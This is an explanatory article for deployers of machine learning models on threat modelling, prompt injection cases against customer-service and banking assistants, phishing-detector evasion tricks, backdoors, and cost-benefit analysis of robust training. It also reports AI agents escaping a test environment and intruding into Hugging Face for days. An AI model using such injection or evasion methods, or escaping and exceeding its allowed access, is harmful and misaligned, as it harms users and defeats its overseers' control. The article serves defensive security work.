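# Security lessons for deployers of machine learning models: who can reach a model, what they can do to it, and what to fix first

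## What a deployed model is exposed to

A machine learning model is software that takes its behaviour from examples instead of from rules a programmer wrote. Companies use models to filter spam, detect malware and spot fraud, and, more recently, to answer customers and carry out tasks. The organisation that puts a model into use is its deployer, whether or not it also trained the model. Machine learning security is the study of how people can make a model do things its deployer does not want, and what the deployer can do about it.

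Much of the research is called adversarial machine learning, a term the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) uses for attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning systems. In the mid-2000s researchers showed that altered messages could get past the simple classifiers in spam filters, and in 2013 others found a similar weakness in the neural networks that classify images. An input altered to make a model get it wrong is called an adversarial example. NIST counted more than 11,000 papers on adversarial machine learning between 2021 and July 2024. Deployers also have to deal with conventional cyberattacks. NIST notes that many AI systems are open to these, but leaves them to other catalogues.

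### The model and the system around it

Suppose an online shop sets up an assistant that customers can write to by chat or email. When an email arrives, a spam filter (itself a model) discards it or lets it through. Code then looks up the sender's address in the customer database. It combines the shop's standing instructions (the system prompt) with the message, the customer's order history and a few help pages, and passes them to a language model as one long text. The language model produces a reply or a request to use a tool to look up an order, change a contact address or issue a refund. More code carries out the request, and the reply is sent from the shop's own mailbox. Because the language model can use tools, the assistant is an agent.

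The language model is one step in that chain. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) stresses the difference between an ML model and an ML system, which is the model together with everything that prepares its input and acts on its output. Some inputs never reach a model. Network intrusion detection software, for instance, typically compares traffic with a list of known attacks first and handles any match without machine learning. *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), asks designers to work out what the rest of the system would do if the model's error rate suddenly rose, and how anyone would notice, since the model cannot be trusted to report it.

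The shop is invented, but products like it exist. The security company Zenity built a replica of a customer-service agent that Microsoft had presented as an example of its Copilot Studio platform, and connected it to a test copy of a Salesforce customer database. CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* describes how the agent disclosed complete customer records. Microsoft has since blocked the particular text Zenity used to extract them. Zenity's own account, *Pwn the Enterprise*, reports finding more than 3,500 Copilot Studio agents on the public internet.

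### Who can reach it

An actor is any person or program whose actions reach the model, with or without ill intent. Access is what that actor can read, write or trigger in each part of the system. For the shop it divides roughly like this:

| Actor | Can read | Can write | Can trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous visitor | Chat replies, public help pages | Chat messages, including any name or address typed into them | Tools that need no login, such as emailing a transcript |
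| Account holder | Their own orders and profile | Messages, profile fields, reviews | Refunds and changes to their own account |
| Outsider whose text the model reads | At most a reply | An email, an attachment, a web page | Any tool the model can call while it processes that text |
| Staff | Customer records and logs; for administrators, the system prompt and code | Help pages; for administrators, instructions and permissions | Internal tools, new versions of the system |
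| Supplier of data or software | Whatever its component handles | Training data, model files, code libraries | Its own code inside the shop's systems |
| Another program | Whatever its credentials open | Requests, and results that go back to the model | The same tools as a person, many times a minute |

Anonymous visitors nominally have the least access, but Inti De Ceukelaire of the security company Intigriti earned more than $50,000 in rewards for reporting flaws in customer-service chatbots. *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?* (Heaton, 2026) explains one of these flaws, which involved the transcript feature in the table. Some chatbots did not properly check who was requesting the transcript. By forging a sender address and typing an instruction into the chat, De Ceukelaire could make a company's real support mailbox send a phishing message to someone else.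 Intigriti's *Hacking AI customer service agents* also covers ways to bypass multi-factor authentication and extract one-time passcodes.

The check that separates a visitor from an account holder can fail. In March 2026, Meta announced an AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram. *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that attackers used a VPN to appear to be in an account owner's region, then asked the assistant to change the email address on the account. Meta put the number of potentially compromised accounts at 20,225 (*Meta AI Support Breach*, Tech Times, 2026). The accounts at risk were those without two-factor authentication (Whittaker, 2026, *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*). *Meta AI Bug Exposes Over 20,000 Instagram Accounts* (Muncaster, 2026) attributes the breach to a failure to verify the email address during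 a password reset. Any reset form needs that check, whether or not it uses a model.

Genuine account holders can be attackers too. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), an early guide by Microsoft staff, notes that many attacks begin with legitimate access to a model's programming interface. It tells reviewers to ask which customers and partners hold credentials, and how quickly the deployer could revoke them.

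Deployers most easily overlook outsiders because they never log in. Outsiders only need to write something that the model will later process. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a security firm's test of the assistant at Bunq, a European digital bank. The firm transferred €0.02 and put instructions in the payment's description field. When the recipient asked the assistant for recent transactions, it fetched the description along with the rest, and the hidden text could turn the answer into a phishing message inside the bank's own app. The firm sells protection against such attacks, and no criminal is known to have used this one. Any email to the shop's support address could carry instructions to the model in the same way.

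When staff use an agent, the risk often comes from the agent's permissions. Beede's *Confused Deputies in Slack* describes a month-long exercise against two agents that employees used through Slack, a workplace chat service. The agents acted through service accounts, which are logins that belong to a program, with wider permissions than the employee who was asking. An employee could therefore use the agent to get what the company's own rules would have refused. Staff also do harm by accident. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* covers accidental misuse in the same analysis as attacks, including cases where people accept a wrong answer because the design makes errors hard to see.

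Suppliers have access to the model before the deployer does. Developers collect training text from lists of web addresses, and NIST describes how an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains on such a list and replace their content. A ready-made model can contain a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, and researchers have built backdoors that persist through later retraining and safety training. A shop that rents its language model cannot inspect the data used to train it.

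Axios' *Your agents can be hacked by other agents* (2026) reports a prediction from the Black Hat security conference that attackers will increasingly break into agents instead of deceiving people. This is still largely a forecast. Axios notes that many of the incidents AI companies have been dealing with involve agents that acted in unintended ways, without one agent breaking into another.

### The basic kinds of attack

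Evasion means getting something past a detector, such as a fraudulent message past the shop's spam filter. NIST and most researchers use the word for attacks with adversarial examples. Apruzzese and colleagues would use it only for the attacker's goal, since an attacker can also get past a detector by corrupting its training data or avoiding the model entirely, and often has easier methods than computing an adversarial example.

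Poisoning is tampering with the training data or with the model itself. If the shop retrains its spam filter on whatever customers mark as junk, a person with enough accounts can make it discard a competitor's mail. Extraction is taking information out of the model, which can be personal data, the system prompt, or enough of the model's behaviour to build a working copy. NIST cites an experiment in which a small fixed set of questions recovered more than 60% of the system prompts for certain models and datasets.

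A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to produce output its developer trained it to refuse, such as a role-play or a request written in a cipher. Prompt injection is text that a language model treats as an instruction even though the deployer meant it as data. It is indirect when the attacker plants the text in content the model reads later, as in the Bunq test.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data separately, so that the database can never run the data. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that language models have no such fix. A language model only predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word,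 from all the text so far, and nothing inside it separates commands from content. Filters and special training make a successful injection less likely but may never rule it out.

David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a privileged component that people without its privileges can steer. The remedy is then to limit those privileges. A model processing a party's text should have only that party's privileges, a rule David C takes from an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. The shop would not let a stranger issue refunds, so its assistant should not be able to issue them while handling a stranger's email.

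The last kind is an ordinary software flaw, such as a missing identity check, a leaked password, or a library with a known vulnerability. Meta's failure was of this kind, although the attackers reached it by talking to a chatbot.

### Describing an attacker

A threat model describes who might attack a system and how. In machine learning, it usually covers the attacker's goal, knowledge, capability and strategy.

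NIST sorts the goals of attacks on language models into four classes: stopping the assistant from working for others, making it act for the attacker's ends, obtaining private information, and getting round limits on its use. Deployers give away some of what attackers know about their systems. NCSC warns that if a company announces which public model it built its own on, an attacker can develop an attack on the public model at leisure and then use it against the company's model.

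Capability is what the attacker can do. NIST lists four capabilities against language models: sending queries, altering documents or web pages that the model will read, altering training data, and altering the model. These all concern what goes into the model. A deployer also has to consider what can come out of it, because the damage in the transcript case came from permission to send email. Strategy is how the attacker uses knowledge and capability, step by step, to reach the goal.

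Apruzzese and colleagues object that researchers usually define these four parts for the model alone, not the whole system. An attacker who knows everything about the model but nothing about the software that prepares its input has only limited knowledge of the system. That software may change a carefully built input before it reaches the model.

How much an attacker can learn also depends on the kind of system. Apruzzese and colleagues call a system open if its source code is public, like the driving software OpenPilot, and closed if people can use it but cannot inspect its code or components, like Google Translate. In an invisible system, ordinary users cannot easily tell that a model is at work. They may not know whether, when or why it reacted to them, and any effect may reach them late or mixed with the effects of other systems. One installation can be all three at once. The shop's chat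 window is closed to customers, its spam filter is invisible to the people who send mail, and the whole installation is open to the engineers who built it. Invisibility slows trial and error because the attacker gets no clear signal of success, but it does not stop a first attempt that happens to work.

### Why "white-box" and "black-box" are too vague

Security reports often use a colour to describe how much an attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing, and a gray-box attacker is somewhere in between. NIST still uses these terms and defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data.

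Other papers define these terms differently. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers from the leading security conferences of 2019 to 2021 and found that the white-box attacker knows the training data in one paper but not in a second. A third paper describes nearly the same attacker as the second but calls it gray-box. One paper's black-box attacker had no substitute data to practise on, while another's had ready-trained models for the same task. Definitions still varied in 2025, when *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* defined a white-box attacker as one who may have internal access to some of the assets, which would be gray-box by NIST's definition.

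For a deployer, the larger problem with the term "black box" is that nobody specifies which parts of the system are in the box. A supplier's claim that a product "resists black-box attacks" may be true of the model but not cover the mailbox, the database or the refund tool. "Access" is used just as vaguely. One paper in the survey described its attacker, in the same sentence, as having no access to the model and having access through its programming interface.

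Apruzzese and colleagues recommend dropping the colours. They would have authors write perfect, limited or zero knowledge, name the component it applies to, and state for each component whether the attacker can read it or write to it. The form of the output matters as well, since a numerical score tells an attacker far more than a bare yes or no. For a stranger who emails the shop, the entry might run:

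- Knowledge: zero of the spam filter and the system prompt; limited of the language model, whose maker the shop names on its website.
- Write access: the subject, body and attachments of any number of messages, and a sender address that may be forged.
- Read access: the text of the reply, if one comes; no direct access to the customer database.
- Can trigger, through the model: order lookup, change of contact address, refund.

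The last line is the alarming one, and "black-box attacker" would have hidden it.

### Three questions for a deployer

Who can reach the model? In the shop's case, anyone who can send an email, along with everyone else in the table.

A stranger can try to get the assistant to disclose an order history, change the address on an account or pay out a refund.

Advice differs on which weakness to fix first. Apruzzese and colleagues estimate how likely an attack is from its cost and benefit to the attacker, combine that with the damage to get the risk, and then ask whether a countermeasure is worth its cost. Microsoft warns that multiplying damage by likelihood gives false reassurance in a very large service, where a failure that occurs once in a million conversations may occur thousands of times a day. It would rank weaknesses by damage and use likelihood only to decide the form of the response.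 A small shop handles far fewer conversations, but an attacker who finds a one-in-a-million input can send it again every minute. For the shop, both methods give top priority to removing the assistant's access to the refund and address-change tools while it handles unverified mail, and having ordinary code confirm the customer's identity before either tool runs. This costs little and works however the sender words the message.

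## What attackers did to Facebook's filters and a phishing detector

To judge how likely an attack is, a deployer needs a record of what attackers do. In 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues, including staff of Facebook's owner Meta and the security company Norton, compiled one for evasion attacks. The cases date from 2020 to 2022, before attackers could hand much of their work to a language model, but they are still a useful check on what researchers had assumed.

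More than half of the 88 conference papers in the group's survey dealt with evasion, mostly by adversarial examples. An attacker who holds a copy of the model can work out how to alter an input $x$ from the model's gradient, a set of numbers showing how the model's error would respond to a small change in each pixel. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, describe the best-known method, projected gradient descent, which repeats one step:

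$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{\epsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big)$$

Here $L$ is the model's error on the true label $y$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. Each step changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the error. Clip keeps the total change to any pixel within $\epsilon$, so a person does not notice it. An attacker without a copy of the model can estimate the gradient by sending many similar inputs and comparing the answers.

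Public records held little evidence of attacks on machine learning models. In August 2022, the AI Incident Database contained more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. A search for "evasion" returned two, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. The database would not include attacks that nobody noticed, so Apruzzese and colleagues went to companies that run detectors.

### Facebook's four layers

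Suppose a spammer wants to post a pornographic image on Facebook with text that tempts people to click a link. Research papers usually assume that a single classifier examines the image, blocks or allows it, and lets the spammer see the result. At Facebook, as Apruzzese and colleagues describe it, that classifier was the last of four layers, and a post had to get past all of them:

- Automation: does the action come from a script, a bot or an emulated phone? This layer covers reading as well as posting, and visitors who have not logged in. It also stops anyone who tries to probe a classifier with a rapid series of variants.
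- Access: did the sender obtain permission to post legitimately? This layer looks for fake and hijacked accounts, fake advertisers and stolen access tokens.
- Activity: does the account behave like an ordinary user's? Spammers differ in how they connect to other people, in their mix of actions and in their speed.
- Application: does the content itself break a rule, for instance on nudity, hate speech or gun sales? The deep learning models that researchers like to attack do their work here. If the other layers function, most of the violations left at this point are small and come from genuine users.

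A spammer whose post disappears cannot tell which layer caught it. Each layer combines several kinds of model with hand-written rules, and the layers share information. If the fake-account detector flags an account as suspicious but without enough confidence to block it, the activity layer may allow that account fewer posts. A separate stage then chooses the response, which can be a ban, removal of the post, a CAPTCHA or no action for now. The same post can get different responses at different times. A spammer may therefore keep altering the image when the account was what led to the post being caught.

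One of the paper's reviewers objected that a spammer uploading an image does much the same as millions of other users. Apruzzese and colleagues replied that professional spammers need volume, because hardly anyone who sees an advertisement for fake sunglasses buys a pair and a single post earns almost nothing. Someone who posted rarely and took care to imitate a normal user would be hard to catch. The researchers considered it acceptable for the activity layer to miss such people, since few would put in so much effort for so little return. That judgement depends on how much effort the imitation took in 2022.

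The case study describes a design and gives no figure for the spam that got through.

### The phishing detector

To study attacks that partly worked, Apruzzese and colleagues looked at a security company's commercial phishing detector. The detector takes a screenshot of a web page and runs several image classifiers on it, which identify logos, compare the page with known sites and look for login forms. It then scores how likely the page is to be phishing. If the score is inconclusive, a human analyst reviews the page.

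In July 2022 the detector processed hundreds of thousands of pages. Among those imitating the 40 most frequently targeted sites, it marked 9,174 as uncertain. Two of the authors went through these screenshots, asking of each whether it could be an adversarial example, and stopped when they had 100 candidates. By then they had looked at about 4,600. The rest were pages unlike anything in the training data, such as one with a company's new logo. The 100 candidates contained these tricks:

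| Trick | Pages |
|---|---|
| Altered style of the company name | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| A different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several overlaid forms or a grid of images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" wording | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages used more than one trick. Six pages had neither a logo nor a company name. One page asked for a "Passwrd". Most of the tricks interfere with optical character recognition, the software that reads text from an image. Phishers have used such methods for decades, and none of the tricks requires knowledge of the model.

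Phishers also had little chance to use more refined attacks such as gradient estimation, which needs a long series of quick results from the model. To learn how the detector had classified their page, they would have had to subscribe to the company's product, visit the page and wait for it to appear on a blocklist.

Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out that attackers used gradients. An attacker could have blurred a logo by guesswork or by computation, and only the attacker would know for certain. The sample also contains only pages that the detector scored as uncertain, whereas a successful adversarial example would tend to produce a confident wrong answer and never reach an analyst. The counts are good evidence that attackers used crude tricks and that these caused the detector trouble, but weaker evidence that nobody used anything else. They also do not show what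 share of all phishing pages used each trick. The group has published all 100 screenshots for others to check.

### A contest in which the fewest queries won

Researchers often measure the cost of an attack by its queries, meaning the number of inputs the attacker sends to the model. A contest that ran for 42 days from August 6, 2021 shows what this leaves out. Contestants received ten phishing pages and had to alter the underlying HTML so that each page still looked the same but got past seven detectors. The detectors returned a probability of phishing, and a page passed if the figure was below 0.1. Teams with equal scores were ranked by queries. Apruzzese and colleagues obtained the organisers' records for the four teams that got all ten pages past all seven detectors:

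| Place | Queries | People | First submission | Last submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | 2 | Day 31 | Day 42 |
| 2 | 343 | Not known | Day 31 | Day 41 |
| 3 | 608 | 1 | Day 5 | Day 12 |
| 4 | 9,982 | Not known | Day 17 | Day 42 |

The winning attack used 97% fewer queries than the one in fourth place, but the ranking by working time may be close to the reverse. The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, needed up to 42 days, or 84 person-days, while the person in third place worked alone and finished in 12 days. The paper calls this an eightfold difference, but its figures give a sevenfold one. The fourth team probably left most of the work to a script.

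The 84 person-days are an upper limit, since nobody recorded what the winners did before day 31. The public leaderboard also affected the results, because from day 12 everyone knew they had to beat 608 queries. The winners say they gave up a plan to build copies of the detectors because it would have taken too many queries. Phishers outside a contest have no leaderboard and would probably choose the script.

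The number of queries still matters to an attacker when someone is monitoring them. Eykholt and colleagues attacked a small image classifier and found that successive queries closely resembled one another. They then added a detector that compared each new query with the previous 50. On a classifier trained to resist adversarial examples, the detector caught 93 of 100 attacks that used projected gradient descent and 87 of 100 that used only the model's scores. An attacker could evade it by sending enough harmless images between the real attempts, but this would take more queries and a guess about how far back the detector looked. A query count is therefore a better measure of the attacker's risk of detection than of the work involved.

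Expert attackers could evade a detector without querying it at all. In a 2020 contest of the same name, defenders submitted malware detectors and attackers then tried to get 50 malicious programs past them. The winning detector, which included a layer meant to detect probing, stopped 77% of the malware submitted. The winning attackers got all 50 programs past every detector by hiding each one inside another program. They said simple, known techniques had been enough.

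### From cost and benefit to a decision

These cases led Apruzzese and colleagues to propose that every threat model should include costs, for the attacker as well as the defender. Their method has three steps:

1. Compare the attacker's benefit with the attacker's cost. High benefit at low cost makes an attack very likely, and low benefit at high cost makes it unlikely. If both are high or both are low, the attack still counts as likely.
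2. Combine the likelihood with the damage a successful attack would do. If both are high, the risk is high. If only one is, the risk is mild.
3. Compare the risk with the cost of a defence, including its upkeep and any loss of performance. A cheap defence against a high risk is worth building, and an expensive one against a low risk is not. Anything in between is a matter of judgement.

A phisher can get past the detector by blurring a logo or by computing an adversarial page. Blurring a logo takes minutes, and a successful page may bring in stolen passwords, so this attack is very likely. If stolen passwords do serious damage, the risk is high, and adding blurred logos to the training data takes fairly little work. Computing an adversarial page has the same benefit but requires a substitute model and someone who can build it. The first step still rates that attack as likely because its benefit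 is high, but a phisher who can blur a logo has no reason to use it. The grid rates each attack separately, so a deployer also has to compare them. Apruzzese and colleagues similarly call elaborate attacks unrealistic if a simpler one reaches the same goal.

The costs are hard to estimate. In the survey, 27% of the papers did not mention cost, and those that measured it often left out human time. The survey proposes estimating how long it took to write the attack's code, for example from the dated record of changes that programmers keep, but concedes that this is imperfect. Raff and colleagues have worked out a break-even formula for one kind of defence, the robust model.

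An estimate of an attack's damage depends on whose losses it counts. Apruzzese and colleagues imagine a company that sells a malware detector, a customer who relies on it, and an attacker who gets ransomware past it. If the customer pays the ransom, the attacker gains what the customer loses, while the seller usually loses little because its contract protects it or an insurer pays. If the customer refuses, the attacker gains nothing, but the customer still has to rebuild its systems, perhaps by paying the seller to help. Because the seller decides how good the detector is but the customer bears most of the loss when it fails, a deployer that buys a detector should estimate the damage itself.

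### The case for assuming the worst attacker

Many researchers argue that a defence should hold against an attacker who knows how it works and can query the model without limit, not just against the attacker one expects. This standard goes back to Athalye and colleagues, who showed that most of the defences they examined only hid the gradient and that an attacker who knew this could easily get round them. Eykholt and colleagues quote them as saying that it "is not meaningful to restrict the computational power of an adversary artificially". Under Kerckhoffs's principle, an older rule from cryptography, a system should likewise stay secure when everything about it except the key is public.

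In the cost-driven model, secrecy raises the attacker's cost, but a single leak can suddenly remove that protection, and the leak may have nothing to do with machine learning. Proofpoint, an email security company, attached its spam model's scores to the headers of the messages it scanned. Researchers sent it many emails, trained a substitute model on the scores and used the substitute to design messages that got past the original. In another case, a badly configured server exposed source code and credentials belonging to Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, which could have let an attacker download information about its models.

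In July 2022 Joshua Saxe, chief scientist of the AI team at the security company Sophos, wrote on Twitter that adversarial examples were not a first priority there. Battista Biggio, a leading researcher in the field, answered that studying them helps find blind spots and makes attacks harder. Konstantin Berlin, who headed the Sophos team, asked why Sophos should put them first when so many attacks of more common kinds already got through. Berlin thought most of the effort in an attack goes into building a tool that produces varied malware without leaving a recognisable mark. He expected Sophos to block most published attacks within hours if anyone used them on a large scale.

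Apruzzese and colleagues think both sides made valid points about different attackers. Sophos had to deal with large-scale attacks, whereas the attackers in research papers tend to be few and subtle. They accept that researchers should test against an attacker with perfect knowledge, and would be glad if every defence survived one, but they object to papers being rejected only for assuming a weaker attacker. A reviewer asked them to separate two easily confused cases, and they agreed. It is reasonable to rely on a defence that holds against people who can only send queries, but not on one that works only because attackers have not learned what it does.

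Eykholt and colleagues argue that the worst-case standard has made it too easy to publish attacks, because authors can skip the work of getting access. Their example is a 2023 paper about evading a hospital's detector of improper access to patient records. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who is assumed to have the detection model and to know at least part of the access log. They put 30% of one week's log at 24,749 entries, but a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would know of only about 140. Anyone who knew the rest would probably work in the IT department and could avoid the detector altogether.

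The worst-case test shows how much a deployer can trust a defence once it is in place, while the cost-driven approach helps decide which defence to adopt first. The cost-driven result goes out of date whenever the cost of an attack changes.

### The falling cost of attack

That price has fallen sharply. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, start from a simple formula for an attacker who wants money:

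value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the weakness and building the attack

Suppose, for illustration, that each victim is worth $1 to an attacker. An attack on a program with 10 million users that costs $1 million to develop earns a profit of $9 million. An attack on a program with 10,000 users might cost only $50,000 because the program is less well protected, but the attacker would lose $40,000. Small programs have been fairly safe because attacking them is unprofitable. If a language model cuts the development cost to $5,000, the attack on the smaller program earns a profit of $5,000.

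Models can also raise the profit per victim. Criminals have had to choose between attacking many people in the same way and studying one valuable target closely, since close study takes human time. Carlini and colleagues tested how well language models could do this work on half a million emails from the energy company Enron. A conventional scanning tool found slightly more than 300 passwords, and just under 70% of its hits were right. A language model found over 600, with more than 95% right. The scan cost $1.50 with the conventional tool and roughly $60 to $100 with the cheapest models, so the model was the better choice if a password was worth more than 40 cents. Prices were falling quickly. The small model GPT-4o mini was more precise at this task than the original GPT-4 and cost a hundredth as much.

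A language model's mistakes matter less to an attacker than to most other users. If a tenth of the attempts fail because the model reported a weakness that doesn't exist, the attacker loses about a tenth of their value.

In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, AI agents at OpenAI got out of their closed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI describes the intrusion as an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test. These events put the May 2025 assessment by Carlini and colleagues out of date. They had still considered models worse than human experts at finding weaknesses, and expected them to help mainly with simple attacks on many targets.

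The incident gives an idea of how persistent a software-driven attack can now be. The replay in Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026) contains 17,613 recovered actions in about 6,280 clusters. The company's timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), runs from 02:28 UTC on July 9 to 14:14 on July 13. That is about four and a half days, with an average of one action every 22 seconds. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents were active inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half of those days.

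Most of the attempts failed, as Lorica points out in *I keep thinking about these 17,600 attempts* (2026), but the failures hardly mattered. The agents dropped what did not work, switched channels when blocked and later returned to earlier leads. A human team could do the same, but it would have to pay people for every failed attempt. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) concludes that such tools lower the cost of a broad and patient campaign.

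However, an action may be a single command, and the number of actions doesn't measure what the computing cost. Much of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had not released, and the company had switched off certain safeguards for the test. Few criminals had anything comparable in July 2026.

A ransom attack on a company network later that year is closer to ordinary crime. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* reports that a human attacker used AI agents to do work that would normally take people about two weeks. The work took less than 10 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours*, which adds that the methods were not especially new. The two-week figure is Unit 42's own estimate, and Unit 42 belongs to Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products. The attacker claimed to have used leading models while negotiating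 the ransom, and investigators found traces consistent with that claim. In April 2026, Unit 42 expected attackers to have such abilities within a year. CyberScoop reports that Unit 42 was seeing the first cases five months later.

### Redoing the estimate

The three steps of the cost-driven model still work at these prices, but some of the answers change. The clearest example is the patient spammer who posts rarely and imitates a normal user. Apruzzese and colleagues expected few of them because the effort was high and the return low. A language model can now write varied posts and space them out over weeks for many accounts at once. Each post still earns as little as before, and the spammer still needs accounts that survive the access layer. Those accounts may now be the larger expense, which makes the checks on them more valuable.

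The phishing contest would also go differently now. In 2021, the third-place contestant relied on knowledge of HTML, while the fourth-place team relied on a script that kept trying. An agent that understands HTML can combine the two approaches. A query limit still forces an attacker to use fewer queries or spread them over many accounts, but a deployer can no longer assume that only a specialist will succeed with a few hundred queries.

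Neither 2026 break-in is evidence that criminals have started using gradients to attack models. The agents at Hugging Face exploited flaws in the software that processes datasets and then collected credentials. Lorica describes the weaknesses in the recent incidents as mostly ordinary, such as accounts with too much access and exposed internal systems. So far, then, agents have multiplied the sort of attack that Apruzzese and colleagues found in 2022. They could also make it easier to build a substitute model, so a deployer whose detector returns exact scores to anyone who asks should not assume that attackers will find the work too tedious.

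Some defensive work has also become faster. Hugging Face used a language model to analyse the attackers' log and finished in hours what would usually take days. This helps with the third step of the estimate, but only for deployers who have the model and the logs ready and can patch quickly once they know what is wrong.

Lorica advises companies to review any protection that depends on obscurity or on an attacker's impatience. In an online shop, examples would be a refund tool at an unpublished address, or an assistant that refuses a fraudulent request the first twenty times. An agent can keep looking for the address or rewording the request for days.

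## Deciding whether to harden a model: the calculation by Raff and colleagues

Developers train a robust model to keep giving right answers on adversarial examples. This defence does not depend on secrecy or on attackers giving up, but Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most companies should do without it. Raff works at the security company CrowdStrike, Benaroch at Syracuse University and Farris at the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton. The final version of the paper, published in the proceedings of a 2025 conference on AI and ethics, has the same equations and cases.

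### What robustness costs

Developers usually make a model robust by attacking it during training. They alter a training example so that the model gets it wrong, for instance with projected gradient descent, and then train the model on the altered version. They have to repeat this throughout training because the model keeps changing. Raff and colleagues estimate that this makes the computing cost 100 to more than 1,000 times that of ordinary training. At $100,000, the top of their range for ordinary training, the cost would rise to at least $10 million, and a company would pay it again each time it retrained the model. Their figures come from 2018 and 2019 sources, so the multiple is a better guide than the dollar amounts.

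Robust models also tend to be less accurate on inputs that nobody has tampered with. An ordinary model learns any pattern that helps it predict, including weak correlations that aren't causal. These help on normal inputs, but an attacker can easily fake or break them, so a robust model can't rely on them.

In a 2020 survey that Raff and colleagues cite, only 6 of 28 companies were ready to assign staff to building robust models.

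### The break-even point

The calculation compares the average cost of errors per prediction for an ordinary and a robust model. It uses five quantities:

- $A$, the accuracy of the ordinary model
- $p$, the share of all inputs that are attacks
- $z$, the accuracy lost by making the model robust
- $c_n$, the cost of an ordinary error
- $c_a$, the cost of an error that an attacker causes

Every attack on the ordinary model succeeds. The robust model gets attacks wrong only as often as it gets anything else wrong. The two models cost the same when

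$$c_n(1-p)(1-A) + c_a p = c_n(1-p)(1-A+z) + c_a p(1-A+z)$$

The ordinary model is on the left and the robust model on the right. On each side, the first term is the cost of ordinary errors and the second the cost of successful attacks. Subtracting $c_n(1-p)(1-A)$ from both sides and collecting the terms that contain $z$ gives the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting:

$$z = \frac{c_a\,p\,A}{c_n(1-p) + c_a\,p}$$

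If both kinds of error cost the same, this simplifies to $z = pA$. Suppose the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks. Then $z$ is 0.95 percentage points, so a robust model that is less than 94.05% accurate costs more than it saves, even if training it is free.

Attacks often cost more than ordinary errors. If a bank's model approves a bad loan by mistake, the borrower may pay the money back or a court may order it. A fraudster will already have moved the money abroad. Raff and colleagues accept that the two costs can differ by orders of magnitude, and that a robust model can then be worthwhile. For an ordinary model with 95% accuracy, the formula gives these limits on $z$, in percentage points:

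| Share of inputs that are attacks | Attack costs the same as an ordinary error | Attack costs 10 times as much | Attack costs 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.95 | 8.7 | 48 |
| 0.1% | 0.095 | 0.94 | 8.6 |
| 0.01% | 0.0095 | 0.095 | 0.94 |

The limit depends mostly on the product of the attack share and the cost ratio, so an estimate of either that is wrong by a factor of ten will usually make the limit wrong by nearly as much. A drop of 48 points, the limit in the top right corner, would leave a model that is right 47% of the time, which is worse than a coin toss on a yes-or-no question. A deployer with losses on that scale could justify almost any usable robust model, but would also have good reason to look for another way to stop the attacks.

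### Training costs and assumptions

The cost of robust training comes on top. Since everything else in the formula is per prediction, the deployer has to spread the extra training cost over all the predictions the model will make before it is replaced. If $D_R$ is that cost per prediction and both kinds of error cost the same amount $c$, the robust model pays only if

$$c > \frac{D_R}{pA - z}$$

Suppose robust training costs an extra $1 million and the model makes 10 million predictions, so that $D_R$ is 10 cents. With 95% accuracy, 1% attacks and a loss of half a point, an error has to cost more than $22. If the loss is a full point, $pA - z$ is negative and the robust model never pays, however expensive the errors are. (The paper's own equations have a missing $z$ in one place and a minus for a plus in another, but its results for equal costs are correct.)

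The calculation's assumptions about attacks favour the robust model. Raff and colleagues cite tests in which attackers with incomplete knowledge of a model succeeded at most 33% of the time. At that rate, the acceptable loss in the equal-cost example falls from 0.95 points to 0.28. Real robust models also fail against some attacks, which lowers the acceptable loss further. If the calculation comes out against a robust model even under assumptions that favour it, a deployer can be fairly confident in the result.

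A weaker point is that the formula takes the attack share $p$ as given. The share rises once someone finds an input that works, so a figure measured before then can be much too low. Raff and colleagues also write that a robust model helps most when the ordinary model is least accurate, but their formula gives the opposite result because $z$ rises with $A$. An inaccurate model would have misclassified many of the attacked inputs even without the attack.

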